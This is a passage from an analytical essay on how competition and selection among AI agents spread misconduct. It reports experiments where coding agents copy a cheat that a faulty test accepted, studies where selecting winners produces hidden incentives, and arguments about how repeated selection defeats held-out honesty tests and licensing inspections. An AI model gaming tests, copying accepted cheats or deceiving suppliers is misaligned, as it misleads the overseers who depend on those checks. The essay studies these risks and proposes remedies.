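Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and reached 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

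This is the imitation of success that Alchian described, but much faster. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, but many took their standard from what the group had accepted. Newcomers to a practice also learn partly from seeing accepted work, so whoever decides what to accept has great influence over the standard. If a faulty automatic check makes that decision, it can accept one lapse that the whole team then copies.

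The experiments were unusually favourable to cheating, because no honest program could pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating didn't always persist either. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those who hadn't). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, and in the networks nobody cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, so an agent can evidently keep to a standard that its teammates have dropped. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

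### Is choosing by results the same as rewarding results?

A single choice between finished agents shapes behaviour far less than a long training run does, but the effects add up if developers choose often and build the next agents from the winners.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a simple learner plays against its own previous move. If the learner cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Training scored each move only by its immediate points, so the learner should never have cooperated. Cooperation stands for giving up points now to change future conditions that a developer wants an agent to ignore, such as its influence over a supplier.

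With ordinary policy gradient training, the learners almost never made the investment. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The score for each move stayed the same, but learners in large populations often came to cooperate. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both made this more likely. Similarly, the hidden signalling in MONA's loan experiment returned once the approval score depended on results.

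The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where learners had to predict which articles readers would click. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also led to larger changes in readers' interests and in which readers kept using the service. Among learners with the same accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60%, so it could not be seen in weaker learners.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple game but did little in the news service. A company could similarly rotate its agents between shops, so that an agent that deceived a supplier wouldn't be there to benefit from the lower prices.

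Selection still differs from training because it is limited to agents that already exist. A 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates this with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a phrase, and the first person to manage it does speak French. The other announces in advance a £1,000,000 prize for saying a particular sentence in French, so anyone who wants the money looks up the sentence. Training on a test is like announcing the prize, since models learn to pass whether or not they have the quality the developer wants.

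Choosing among models also has limits when good candidates are rare. In the post's example, 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, so a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. The same arithmetic applies to choosing by profit. If 5% of a developer's agents cheat, and cheats are twice as likely to win a sales trial, a single trial produces a cheating winner 9.5% of the time, whereas training on sales could teach all of the agents to cheat. Repeated selection increases the risk. If the developer makes each new batch from the previous winners, and the odds that the winner cheats double every time, the fifth winner is a cheat 63% of the time.

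A developer can reduce this risk by keeping an honesty test out of training and using it to reject dishonest winners. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others are better kept out of it, because what developers leave out determines how well they can still measure alignment. Repeated selection also makes a held-out test gradually less reliable, since each round favours agents that happen to fool it.

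Choosing standards by their results is usually even slower, and a committee can reject a bad rule, as at the hospital that revises its procedures. A rule telling agents to make up quotes from rivals might raise profits, but few committees would publish it. The committee's check disappears if a program rewrites an agent's rubric every night to increase sales and then trains the agent on the new version. The agent would still be scored by a rubric, but its training would indirectly reward outcomes.

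### Holding a standard against competition

Alchian writes that if somebody moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, although nobody has changed route. Laws can similarly help honest agents by changing which conduct is profitable, without changing developers' motives.

Liability does this by making misconduct expensive, and courts already have standards of care to apply. But by the time a court has ruled on one agent's trick, thousands of other agents may have copied it, and Vaid's audit result suggests that many would keep using it.

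Licensing acts earlier, because a regulator can keep an agent off the market until it passes an inspection. An agent that cuts corners and never gets a licence earns nothing to reinvest. But developers will train their agents just to pass the inspection, unless the regulator keeps changing the test and checks what agents do after they are licensed.

Professional bodies can support people inside a company who want to keep to a standard. Moore mentions Shaw's suggestion that professions mediate between the corporation's corrupting power and the good of the practice. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe agent is in a stronger position if she could be barred from the profession for approving it, because her employer can't easily find a more obliging replacement. For AI, such a body could license the people who test agents and accept their work. It would also need the power to discipline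 its members, since professions have sometimes used their standards to protect insiders.

Ought hoped that future norms and laws, perhaps resembling existing rules on algorithmic transparency, would strengthen process-based systems. Such rules could make developers more likely to settle on these systems, because they would bind competitors as well as the developer that already wants to comply. They would have less effect on a competitor in a country that doesn't enforce them, unless buyers at home were also liable for the agents they import.
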